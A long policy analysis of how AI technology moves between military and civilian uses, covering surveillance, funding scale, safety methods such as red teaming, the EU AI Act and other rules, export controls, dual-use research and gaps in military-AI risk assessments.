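In 2020 Persistent Surveillance Systems flew planes over Baltimore for the police and photographed most of the city every second. The company's founder, Ross McNutt, had earlier developed a similar system for the US Air Force to use in Iraq. Analysts could follow a car or a person backwards and forwards in time from the scene of a crime. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the programme violated the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches, because it let police reconstruct the movements of people they had no reason to suspect. People did most of the tracking, but software that could follow everyone at once would make the problem the court identified worse. An assessment of the system's use in Iraq would be very unlikely to consider American residents' right to privacy.

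The direction of transfer is less clear at borders. US border agents have flown unarmed versions of the Predator, a military drone, since 2005. But Anduril supplied the border agency with surveillance towers, which use AI to pick out people and vehicles, early on, before selling related software to the armed forces. Someone who saw only the finished tower might wrongly count it as a spin-off from military technology.

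Some developers now design systems for both military and civilian use. STEADFAST, a Dutch research project, is developing teams that combine people and drone swarms for the armed forces and first responders. In a report from the project, *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that data, algorithms and categories move between civil and military uses, and recommends building limits on permitted uses into the design from the start.

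When a military system is adapted for civilian use, it is easy to overlook how it sorts things into categories. Suppose a drone estimates the probability that each warm shape on the ground is a person. An army might want 95 percent certainty (the figures here are invented) before it marks a shape as a possible target, because a false alarm could kill someone. A rescue team would send a searcher at 10 percent, because a missed survivor may die. If the team inherits the army's setting, its map will show few false alarms but leave out people under rubble.

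Longo raises a related worry, that rescuers may come to treat being visible to the system as a condition for getting help. The paper is a literature review, so it identifies possible problems but doesn't measure how often they occur. It is still useful to designers, because a threshold is much easier to change before a fire service has trained its staff around it.

### Can military money speed up frontier AI?

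The four Pentagon contracts of July 2025 were worth at most $200 million each. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion, though a report in August had put it at just over $40 billion. (Annualised revenue multiplies a recent period up to a full year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company will actually earn in 2026.)

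> $200 million ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.3 percent

At that rate Anthropic takes in $200 million in a little over a day. The same amount is between 0.3 and 0.5 percent of OpenAI's revenue, depending on which report is right, and about 0.05 percent of the revenue of Google's parent company, which was more than $400 billion in 2025. Even if each military dollar led to another 60 cents of private research spending, roughly what economists estimated for American aerospace, the total would be well under 1 percent of revenue at all three companies. Anthropic also reached its revenue rate about five months after the Pentagon had cut it off.

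Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael described the relationship similarly. George Washington University's national security news site quotes him as saying that four companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars and "we're just catching up to that".

Other contracts are larger. Bego (2026), in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed $53 billion of contracts with big technology firms between 2018 and 2022. That is about $11 billion a year, whereas the largest American firms spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. The Belfer Center cites estimates that worldwide military spending on AI was about $9.2 billion in 2023 and may reach $38.8 billion by 2028. None of these military sums looks large enough to determine how quickly the leading models advance, though they would not include secret contracts.

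Governments could have a bigger effect by supporting frontier AI companies in a crisis. Bego suggests that if investors lost patience with the cost of frontier AI, governments might feel pressure to support the market for strategic reasons. The companies could then keep spending at a level private investors no longer wanted to fund. This hasn't happened, so an assessor would have to estimate its probability.

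Military money matters more in fields and countries with less private investment. Bego reports that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. She argues that this spending could help smaller countries catch up. An army can be a start-up's first large customer. Several such firms in one city attract engineers and investors, and nearby civilian firms can then hire those engineers and raise money from those investors. Israel, where many technology workers have served in the armed forces, ranks seventh in the world for AI by one index but 29th by economic output.

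Bego's argument is plausible, but her two main examples, Israel and South Korea, are countries where the approach worked, and it did not work in the Soviet Union. A small country has few AI engineers, so a defence boom could also draw them away from hospitals and banks. Bego describes her conclusions as inevitably speculative.

### Safety methods that reached civilian AI

Military research could make civilian AI safer, much as fault trees, which missile engineers developed, helped reactor designers. In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged armed forces to fund research on making AI predictable and robust, and to publish it even when rivals could benefit. EFF reasoned that a rival's unpredictable weapons endanger everyone.

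Red teaming is the most widely adopted example. In American war games of the 1960s, the red team played the Soviet side. Computer security firms later used the term for people who attack a client's systems to find weaknesses, and AI companies now routinely have testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. The method became looser as it moved into civilian use. A military red team usually imitates a particular enemy with known aims, but a 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues found that AI red-teaming exercises differed widely in their purpose, in what testers could access and in what the companies did with the results. A company's statement that it red-teamed a model is therefore little evidence of how safe the model is.

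DARPA has also done roughly what EFF asked. From about 2020 it paid for research on protecting AI from deceptive inputs, such as stickers that make a vision system misread a stop sign. Some of the money went into IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free collection of attacks and defences first released in 2018. Researchers use the toolbox often, but that is weaker evidence of safety than a carmaker's record of testing a product with it and fixing the problems found.

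The US Navy's research office partly funded Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's answer. Medical researchers often use it to check whether a network bases its answer on the disease or on something irrelevant. In 2022 Saporta and colleagues tested seven such methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally did better than the others, but all seven were worse than radiologists at locating the disease. A hospital that relied on the highlighted area could be falsely reassured.

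The AI Cyber Challenge has the best evidence of a direct safety benefit, because people can count the flaws it found in real software. But it improves the security of ordinary software and does little to make an AI model's answers more reliable.

### Secrecy and restrictions on research

Military interest could also make civilian research harder. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons may become central to national defence within five to ten years. Machine learning and robotics would then be critical defence technologies, and governments would be tempted to restrict what researchers publish, where they travel and whom they work with. The United States has already refused visas to some Chinese researchers.

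They think such restrictions would do harm and achieve little, because the necessary software and skills have already spread around the world and the weapons don't need the best chips. One American drone that can fly in swarms uses a computer module rated at 100 trillion operations a second. The American export limit they cite was 4,800 trillion.

A follow-up paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), adds that defence funding could bring military secrecy rules into university laboratories and draw students into classified work without giving them a clear choice. It also warns that a data centre or model that serves an army could become a legitimate target under the laws of war. The paper recommends that universities and companies disclose military funding, separate military staff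 and computers from civilian ones, and let researchers opt in to military projects.

The history of encryption supports part of their case. Until the late 1990s the United States treated strong encryption largely as a military technology and limited its export to protect national security, so software companies also shipped a deliberately weak version for foreign customers. Many programs still supported the weak version in 2015, some 15 years after the restriction ended, when researchers showed that attackers could force browsers and websites to use it. This exposed people who had never needed the export version.

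Secrecy could do similar damage with AI models. A fault that testers find in a classified copy of a commercial model may also exist in the civilian version, and the testers may not be allowed to tell anyone.

The argument about chips applies to a drone that carries its own small computer, but less clearly to the command systems built on large language models that the 2025 paper also lists. Those systems need far more computing power to train, so limits on advanced chips might slow them down. Military funders also don't always want secrecy. DARPA required the finalists in its cyber contest to publish their systems, and the Defense Innovation Unit released the xBD dataset for free.

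Commercial competition is another cause of secrecy. OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition as well as safety, more than two years before its $200 million Pentagon contract. An assessor estimating how much AI's military value hinders civilian research would have to exclude the effects of secrecy that companies would have chosen anyway.

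## Rules that apply when a technology changes sector

Most rules on AI cover either civilian or military use, so a system that changes sector can come under new rules or stop being covered by the old ones. Hardly any make the change itself a reason to reassess the system. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but only for systems that leave military use.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a few uses, such as scraping faces from the internet to build a facial recognition database, and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Article 2 exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself.

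The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains what "exclusively" means. If anyone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to it, and whoever puts it to the new use should make sure it complies. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the new user has to check compliance before starting. Neither text is binding by itself. Recitals help judges interpret a law but don't create duties, and only the EU's Court of Justice, not the Commission, can settle what the Act means.

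Suppose a company builds a surveillance system for an army. The system films streets from a drone and compares faces with a list of wanted fighters.

| Use of the system | Within the AI Act? | Who has to make sure it complies |
|---|---|---|
| The army watches a battlefield | No | Nobody |
| The company also sells it to the police | Yes | The company, with some duties for the police |
| A police force takes over the army's copy | Yes | The police force |
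| The army lends it to a rescue team after a flood | Yes, for the rescue | The rescue team |
| An intelligence agency uses the police copy against a threat to national security | Not for that use | Nobody |

The police would first have to check whether the Act bans their use of the system. They may not scan faces in public in real time except to look for particular victims, prevent a specific threat such as a terrorist attack, or find suspects in certain crimes, and even then they need authorisation. If the Act allows their use, the system counts as high-risk. Its provider has to manage its risks, check the training data and arrange for human oversight, and the police may have to assess the system's effect on people's rights.

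This is a full new assessment, and the army's test results wouldn't be enough for it. If the software wrongly matches one innocent face in 1,000, it raises a false alarm about every five days at a checkpoint that 200 people pass each day, but 100 a day in a city square with 100,000 daily visitors. A police force that takes over the army's copy may also struggle to do the assessment, because it legally becomes the provider but may not have the developer's records, some of which could be classified.

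The bans have applied since February 2025, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties for systems like this one until December 2027. The Act also exempts laboratory research, but not real-world trials. The Commission gives the example of a town testing facial recognition on volunteers during carnival, a trial that normally has to meet all the Act's requirements.

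#### Where national security begins

The AI Act covers ordinary counterterrorism by the police, but intelligence work against the same terrorists can fall outside it. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains why this line is hard to draw. The Court of Justice has defined national security and public security in terms of much the same interests and threats, and distinguishes them by how serious and specific the threat is. A company can't know this when it puts a product on the market.

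The exemption may also be wider than EU law permits. In a 2020 ruling, the Court confined the national security exception to activities that involve no private companies, whereas the AI Act exempts contractors. A future case could narrow the Act's exemption. Verfassungsblog also doubts that building a separate version to avoid the Act would be profitable, since suppliers want to sell to both markets. That may be true of small suppliers, but Anthropic did build a separate Claude for national security customers, although it did so because of their work and not because of European law.

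#### Civilian systems that armies adopt

In spin-on, by contrast, a civilian system that an army starts using falls outside the AI Act for that use, with or without modification. Lawmakers reasoned that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether using it would be illegal. An army that connects a commercial chatbot to its targeting system arguably has to do this review, while one that uses the same chatbot for travel forms doesn't. The review concerns legality, so a system could pass it and still make mistakes too often. States rarely publish the results. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under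 its own policy.

The second reason is a good one, because rules for selling software to hospitals would be a poor guide to when a soldier may shoot. But it doesn't explain why nobody has to reconsider a civilian model's accuracy when it is used on a battlefield.

### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes "matters relating to national defence". According to its explanatory report, the drafters took this wording from the organisation's founding statute, which leaves defence outside its remit. The exclusion is therefore not evidence of how risky the drafters thought military AI was.

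A government may choose not to apply the treaty to its national security activities, but those activities must still respect human rights law. The treaty still covers dual-use systems in so far as their intended use is unrelated to national security, so it would cover the surveillance system once the police used it to investigate ordinary crime. Each government decides how to deal with the risks, and existing laws or administrative measures may be enough. The treaty has no special procedure for systems that come from the military.

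The treaty does not yet fully bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member state. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, so ratification changes little in the police example inside the EU. The treaty could matter more in countries without such a law.

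### The two United Nations tracks

The UN General Assembly deals with military and civilian AI in separate processes. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions on military AI, focusing on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which diplomats were already discussing elsewhere. He published his first report on military AI in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

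That December the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold a three-day meeting on the report. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States had supported the 2024 resolution but opposed this one because it might lead to a global system of regulation. The meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026 and was the first of its kind under the UN, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Its formal product is a factual summary for the Assembly's disarmament committee.

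On the civilian side, the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel in February 2026. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). An Assembly resolution of August 2025 limits the panel to the non-military domain and tasks it with an annual summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

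Neither process assesses individual systems, so a transfer can't trigger a new assessment in either. Because of the division between them, evidence that a face-recognition system fails in crowds would go to the panel, while evidence that it fails in war would go to the Geneva talks, and nobody is responsible for combining the two.

The division probably has political advantages, since a government may be more willing to share evidence about medical AI if other countries can't use the same meeting to ask about its missiles. But contributors don't always keep to the division. Acheson (2025) wrote *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* for the military track, on behalf of a women's peace organisation that opposes all military AI. In it, she warns that governments will also use the technology on their own people through policing and border enforcement.

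### Export controls

Export controls apply when a technology crosses a national border, whichever sector it is going to. An army normally doesn't need an export licence to give its surveillance system to police in the same country. If the maker sells the system to a foreign police force, officials may ask who the buyer is and what it plans to do with it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) controls exports of dual-use items in two ways. First, it lists items by technical properties, such as the precision of a machine tool, and an exporter needs authorisation to send a listed item out of the EU. The list is based partly on those of international bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Second, under end-use control, authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer may want it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country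 under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a purpose has to report it. A similar rule covers surveillance technology that a buyer might use for repression.

End-use control is one of the few rules triggered by spin-on, the move of a civilian technology into military use. A motor needs no licence when a model-aircraft club buys it, but the same motor may need one when the buyer makes attack drones for an embargoed army. Officials consider the buyer and the likely misuse, but not how often the drone will fail.

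American rules also combine lists with end-use controls, and add a list of foreign organisations that can't receive certain goods without a licence. The State Department controls military items, and the Commerce Department controls most dual-use ones. A company can ask the State Department to decide which list its product belongs on, but this kind of reassessment depends on the company asking. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges that it had exported airliners without the right licences. Their backup instruments contained a small motion sensor that was also used in a missile. The sensor was still under military control when used in civilian aircraft, although an airliner is an unlikely source of missile parts.

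#### Models and knowledge

These methods suit goods better than AI models. Customs officers can stop a crate of sensors at a port, and the buyer has to order more when they wear out. A model is a file. One with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes:

> 140 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second ≈ 19 minutes

A file can be sent over a fast office connection, and the recipient can then copy it at almost no cost. Sending a controlled file abroad legally counts as an export, but no officer sees the transfer.

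The EU and the United States generally exempt information that is already public from export controls. Requiring a license to share what anyone can read would be futile and would burden scientists. As a result, export law does little to stop a foreign army from downloading an open model, as Chinese military researchers did with Llama.

In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted open models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Since then, the US has controlled AI exports mainly by restricting chips, and its policy on selling them to China changed direction more than once in 2025. A threshold based on training operations is also easy to avoid, because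 a smaller model adapted for one military task may be more useful for that task than a large general one.

Knowledge is even harder to control. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export even inside the country, but licensing officials can't monitor every laboratory conversation. Héau (2025) describes continuing difficulties in applying export controls at European universities and calls for stronger controls on "intangible" transfers, which involve knowledge or files but no goods.

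In a 2026 backgrounder, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that states had extended their controls to quantum computers and additive manufacturing, but some sensitive know-how still fell below the thresholds. EU rules also exempt basic scientific research. Authorities often use a nine-step scale of technical maturity to decide what counts as basic, and they usually exempt the first two steps. This test made sense when early research had no particular use in view, but it makes less sense when researchers plan for military use from the start, as European funders increasingly encourage them to do.

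### Research designed for both uses

SIPRI calls this "dual-use by design" research. The United States has long funded such work, but the EU kept its civilian and defence research budgets separate. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, funds only research with "an exclusive focus on civil applications", and another fund, created in 2017, pays for defence research. In December 2025 the EU made an exception for defence and dual-use start-ups in one part of Horizon Europe. The European Commission has proposed opening Horizon Europe's successor to dual-use projects from 2028. A legislative text from the European Parliament (2025) justifies the change by citing the urgent need for defence investment by 2030 and spill-overs that would benefit both sectors.

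*Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, an expert report for the Commission, argues more broadly that Europe needs the technology for its security and its economy, and that separate programmes make it harder for civilian and military researchers to cooperate. Ukraine's use of civilian drone technology has been an important influence on this thinking. The report also recommends ethics and safety committees in research institutes, with clear systems for reporting incidents.

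For risk assessment, the best argument for the approach is that it makes the transfer foreseeable. A committee that knows from the start that a navigation system is meant for both ambulances and drones can ask about both uses, a chance the magnetron's engineers did not have. SIPRI suggests that funders could put questions about export controls on their application forms, or fund only organisations that have a compliance programme.

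So far, these are mostly proposals. Funding from a dual-use programme doesn't automatically bring a project under export controls, and SIPRI finds that funding agencies often know little about those controls. Bromley and Maletta (2025) warn in *The Militarization of Technology* that more participants also means more places from which technology can leak. University spin-offs are especially hard for licensing offices to find. An assessment at the application stage would also have to be repeated once there was a product whose failure rate could be measured.

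#### Civil clauses

Many German universities have adopted civil clauses, which commit them to do research only for peaceful purposes. The tradition goes back to 1946 at the Technical University of Berlin, whose predecessor had helped to arm the Nazi state. Japan's Science Council made a similar promise in 1950 and repeated it in 2017, after the defence ministry began to fund university research. The founding convention of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has banned military work since 1954.

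Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025) defend civil clauses in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*. Their strongest argument is that a purely civilian laboratory can publish everything and work with scientists from any country, including rivals, on problems such as climate change. Military work brings secrecy and suspicion, and it may take money away from civilian research. They also think German history shows what can happen when scientists leave responsibility for the consequences of their work to politicians. The paper collects arguments from people who share a position and doesn't measure whether universities with civil clauses cooperate more or contribute less to weapons.

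The openness that the clauses protect also limits their effect. A clause binds the researchers who accept it, but anybody can read their papers, including engineers at an arms company. If the work later enters military use, the university has no duty to review it again and may never find out. Supporters could fairly reply that the clause still affects which problems scientists choose, and that turning a published method for sorting images into a working weapon takes much more work.

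Support for civil clauses is weakening among governments. In 2024 the managers of DESY, a German physics laboratory committed to peaceful research, opened a discussion about allowing military work, and opponents responded with a petition. In March 2026 a court in Bavaria ruled that the state may prohibit civil clauses but can't force universities to cooperate with the military. Bavarian universities can therefore still refuse individual military projects, but they can't commit in advance to refusing all of them.

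## Why analyses of military AI often leave spin-offs out

People who study the risks of military AI may leave out spin-offs because they treat civilian and military AI as separate subjects, as diplomats and lawmakers mostly do. Eight analyses published between 2022 and 2025–26 partly support this explanation. Several cover weapons that reach terrorists or criminals, or the effect of military work on civilian research, but they contain much less about lawful civilian uses, such as a police force adopting software that an army used to track people.

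### Eight analyses and their scope

Two of the analyses come from Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, looked for ways donors could make catastrophe less likely. Its executive summary is *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) is a short follow-up by Matt Lerner, the organisation's head of research. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, covered military decision-making for the Global Challenges Foundation, which reports on the greatest threats to humanity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their effect on global security.

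| Analysis | Scope | Spin-on | Spin-off | Part of the risk judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maas and colleagues, 2023 | Military AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe | Consumer drone production | Weapons reaching terrorists | Both |
| Founders Pledge, 2022 (executive summary) | Strategic risks, such as war between great powers | None | None | Neither |
| Founders Pledge, 2026 | Automated warfare | The Anthropic dispute | Killings outside military conflict | Spin-off, through a forecast |
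| Belfer Center, 2025 | AI in military bargaining and crisis diplomacy | Commercial and open models | None | Spin-on |
| Garcia, 2025 | AI in military decision-making | Facial recognition and other civilian tools | No technology, but effects on civilian research | Only as problems for governance |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 (executive summary) | General-purpose AI in biology, cyber operations, nuclear stability and the military | General-purpose models in military decisions | None | Spin-on |
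| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025 | Military AI and how to regulate it | Language models in command systems | Effects on civilian research, such as secrecy | Effects on research |
| Khlaaf and West, 2025 | How AI developers assess military AI | Commercial models | Lax safety standards that could spread | Both |

The entries for the two executive summaries don't cover the full reports. For example, the summary of Ruhl's report leaves out a forecast about assassination by an autonomous weapon, which the full report cited, according to the Founders Pledge follow-up.

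The sample is small and not random, and it consists of English-language work, mostly by academics and think tanks, so it can't show how common the omission is. The works by Maas and colleagues, the Belfer Center, Garcia and Lerner all lack an estimate of the harm from lawful civilian use of a military system. That would be weak evidence even if the four had been chosen at random. If only half of all analyses had this gap, four chosen at random would all have it 1 time in 16.

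The Founders Pledge follow-up comes closest to a numerical estimate of a spin-off. Lerner worries that cheap automated killing will spread beyond the battlefield, where he says Ukraine's drones can kill a Russian soldier for about $1,000. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 75 percent chance that "slaughterbots", small drones that find and kill people on their own, would kill more than 50 people outside military conflict before 2035. That forecast would come true whether the killers used an army's weapons or built their own from civilian parts, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from military spin-offs.

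The World Economic Forum (2022) published a similar estimate. It expected casualties in "atrocity" attacks on civilians to rise from tens to hundreds, but thought small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons would be little worse than the remotely piloted ones terrorists could already easily use. The exception was assassination, because an autonomous weapon needs no radio link that defenders could jam or trace.

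Maas and colleagues considered terrorists who acquire a swarm of military drones or take over an army's swarm by hacking. They thought this might allow mass-casualty attacks but probably not a global catastrophe, partly because a group would struggle to prepare an attack on that scale unnoticed.

These analyses therefore include spin-offs if the term covers any technology that leaves the armed forces. But their cases all resemble war, with an attacker, a weapon and a count of the dead, none of which is present when a police database returns a faulty match.

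### Reasons the authors give

Maas and colleagues, the Belfer Center, Garcia and Lerner don't explain why they leave out ordinary civilian uses, and they may never have considered these uses. Some authors do explain how they chose their subject, and most spin-offs fall outside it.

Researchers on global catastrophes had mostly studied advanced AI that people might develop outside defence, and had paid little attention to military uses. Maas and colleagues sensibly responded to this gap with a chapter on "specifically military AI systems". They also explain that earlier work on military AI had concentrated on autonomous and nuclear weapons because killer robots have a strong hold on the popular imagination and the study of global catastrophes grew out of concern about nuclear war.

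Ruhl had a more practical reason for leaving spin-offs out. The largest organisations working on autonomous weapons were concerned with humanitarian issues, so he thought donors could achieve more by funding work on strategic risks, the ways military AI might make a great-power or nuclear war more likely. For example, it might leave commanders less time to decide.

The possible death toll is another reason to concentrate on nuclear weapons, and an author with only one chapter could reasonably start with them. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American nuclear war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the target countries alone. Horowitz (2026) notes that a growing number of studies of AI and global politics focus on AI's use in the nuclear domain.

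Sometimes the body requesting an analysis sets its scope. In 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for opinions on "the application of artificial intelligence in the military domain", as quoted by Acheson. A contributor who answered only that question would have no reason to discuss policing, although Acheson did. SIPRI reports that policymakers historically discussed military AI in terms of autonomous weapons, and have paid more attention to the wider subject only since 2023.

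Garcia describes the same division as a governance problem. She writes that most current efforts deal with civilian AI, while several bodies with little coordination deal with military AI. She doesn't offer this as a reason for her own scope, but researchers often write for the forums that ask for their advice, so the division probably affects what they study.

### Reasons that readers have to infer

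Secrecy may help explain why these analyses leave spin-offs out, but it would better explain rough estimates of spin-offs than the near absence of any. Garcia writes that states guard their military AI so closely that others can't assess their intentions. Outside researchers can hardly predict how civilians will use a system that nobody has disclosed. But nuclear forces are secret too, and Maas and colleagues still used published estimates to compare the costs of nuclear weapons and drone swarms.

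Analyses may also leave out spin-offs because many take a long time to cause harm. Maas and colleagues considered only military AI "today or in the near-term", and their judgement about swarms mainly covered the next decade or so. A military tool that reached the police in 15 years would fall outside that period. Delay is a weaker reason for leaving out software, which can spread within weeks, as EternalBlue did.

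Attributing spin-offs to military programs is also difficult, because it depends on whether they would have been developed anyway. The Metaculus forecasters avoided this problem because their question was only about deaths. Their approach is useful to someone who wants to know how dangerous autonomous weapons will be outside war, but not to a government deciding whether to pay for such a weapon.

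Analysts may also leave spin-offs out because they believe civilian companies lead in AI. Garcia writes that private technology companies create most military AI, and the Belfer Center sees advantages for the private sector at every stage, from designing chips to training models. If armies mostly buy their AI from civilian companies, they would seem to have little technology to offer in return.

But armies and their contractors adapt what they buy, and the adapted version may do something the original couldn't. The Belfer Center describes systems that analyse people's behaviour and daily routines to detect civilians passing near a target, so that an attack can pause. The tracking may save lives there, but a police force could use the same ability to follow people nobody suspects of a crime. That would make the tracker a spin-off, even if every camera and model in it came from a civilian company.

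The last possible reason is habit. People who write about technology policy usually count spin-offs as economic benefits, as the European Parliament did when it cited spill-overs as a reason to fund dual-use research. Maas and colleagues do this to a small extent. In their history of military AI, they credit the failed projects of the Strategic Computing Initiative with advancing the field, but they do not discuss harm from those advances in their analysis of risk.

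Analyses of military AI may continue to leave out spin-offs because different groups focus on different effects of AI. The Federation of American Scientists observes that economic policymakers may focus on productivity, national security officials on strategic stability, and civil society groups on issues such as civil rights. If a company turned military tracking software into a police product, the change would concern all three groups. Economic policymakers might record a sale and civil society groups a loss of privacy, while national security officials might not notice the change.

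The belief in a civilian lead seems the most convincing of these reasons, because authors state it openly and it makes spin-offs look unimportant. If it is the main cause, analyses written when more people thought military research was ahead should cover harm from spin-offs in more detail. If they have the same gap, habit or the division between institutions would be a better explanation.

### Would including spin-offs count the harm twice?

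Authors can reasonably defend leaving spin-offs out because people who work on civilian AI already cover the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with contributions from more than 100 experts. It isn't in the table because its scope is a type of technology rather than military use. The risks it covers include help with making biological and chemical weapons, and unreliable answers such as made-up information, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

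Suppose an army adapts a commercial chatbot, and a hospital later buys the adapted version. If the chatbot invents a drug dose, that is the kind of malfunction Bengio and colleagues already discuss. If a military analyst counts it too, a government that adds the two estimates will count the same patients twice.

The division also makes good use of expertise. A specialist in nuclear command is probably a poor judge of hospital software, while a health regulator knows more about it and may be able to order changes, wherever the software came from.

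The defence is a valid objection to adding estimates together, but it doesn't justify not mentioning spin-offs at all. Most of the military analyses have no total that a spin-off could distort. Maas and colleagues ask whether the harm could pass a threshold, while Garcia and the Belfer Center describe risks in words. Any of them could name a likely spin-off and say who ought to assess it. An author who does have a total can list the civilian harm separately and leave it out of the total.

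The argument for leaving spin-offs out also assumes that researchers who study civilian AI are examining them. That is reasonable for a chatbot in a hospital, but both civilian and military AI researchers can miss other transfers.

#### Surveillance tools

A system that tracks people from the air has a single purpose, so it would fall outside a review of general-purpose AI. Analysts of military AI may consider it only as a way to find enemies. So neither these analysts nor reviewers of general-purpose AI were the obvious people to assess the Baltimore police's surveillance flights.

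Civil liberties lawyers do address this kind of harm, and they challenged the flights, but they won only after the planes had flown. An earlier military assessment that mentioned police use would have given the city a reason to consider privacy before it agreed to the flights.

#### Military data

Data can be even easier to miss. Suppose an army records the faces and movements of people in an occupied town and marks some of them as likely fighters, and years later a civilian border agency receives the records. A military analyst would have asked whether the list helped soldiers find the right people. A reviewer of civilian AI models might never see the list, because it isn't a model. The agency could still refuse entry to someone the army marked by mistake, and that person would have no way to find out why.

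Garcia warns that military training data may over-represent certain regions, groups or types of conflict, and that systems can fail badly in unfamiliar situations. She applies this warning to war, but it would apply at least as strongly if the systems were used at an airport, where most travellers are unlike the people in the army's records.

The gap is smaller in the European Union, where the AI Act's upcoming checks on training data should catch some unsuitable military data. Privacy law may also apply to the border agency's copy of the list. Neither helps much if the agency doesn't know how the army chose the names.

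#### Repression

A government could also use military AI against its own population. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide with autonomous weapons as cases that need more research. These cases are hard to include because the paper's threshold requires a million deaths spread across several regions of the world, so a government that killed a million people inside one country wouldn't meet it.

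They need some threshold and admit that any threshold is open to dispute. But this one excludes a very large harm because of where it happens. Human rights researchers study such killings and would benefit from a military analyst's knowledge of what the weapons can do. Double counting is a much smaller danger here than each group leaving the subject to the other.

### When leaving spin-offs out changes a conclusion

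The omission matters little when the conclusion is about a much larger harm. The Metaculus forecast concerns a little over 50 deaths, and the threshold that Maas and colleagues use is 20,000 times higher. Adding that forecast to their analysis wouldn't show that drone swarms are likely to cause a global catastrophe.

Leaving out spin-offs seems even less likely to undermine their conclusion that military AI is more dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons. A civilian copy of an early-warning program wouldn't normally make a commander more likely to believe a false alarm. One possible exception comes from their chapter, where they warn about AI in systems that nuclear command depends on indirectly, such as electricity grids. If a power company adopted a military program and it failed during a crisis, the spin-off would add to the nuclear risk.

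As the example of the trucks and mowers showed, leaving out spin-offs also matters little if civilians would have had the same product anyway, but it can change a close funding decision.

The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula that helps to identify the more serious cases:

> Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might cause harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the damage that follows. Risk is the product of the three factors, so a transfer is most worrying when it raises them all. For example, if an army releases a program that finds software flaws and this doubles all three factors, the risk is eight times as high. If the program doubles the threat but also helps defenders halve the vulnerability, and the consequence stays the same, the risk doesn't change.

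Leaving spin-offs out can also affect the choice of remedy. Ruhl recommended that donors support research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures, which make states more predictable to each other. He wanted to begin with the states most likely to use autonomous weapons, and thought a treaty banning the weapons was less promising. Confidence-building might prevent an accidental war, but it would do nothing about a gang with a home-made weapon. The World Economic Forum saw no practical way to stop the software from spreading, and thought the only plausible answer was to limit the machines that carry it.

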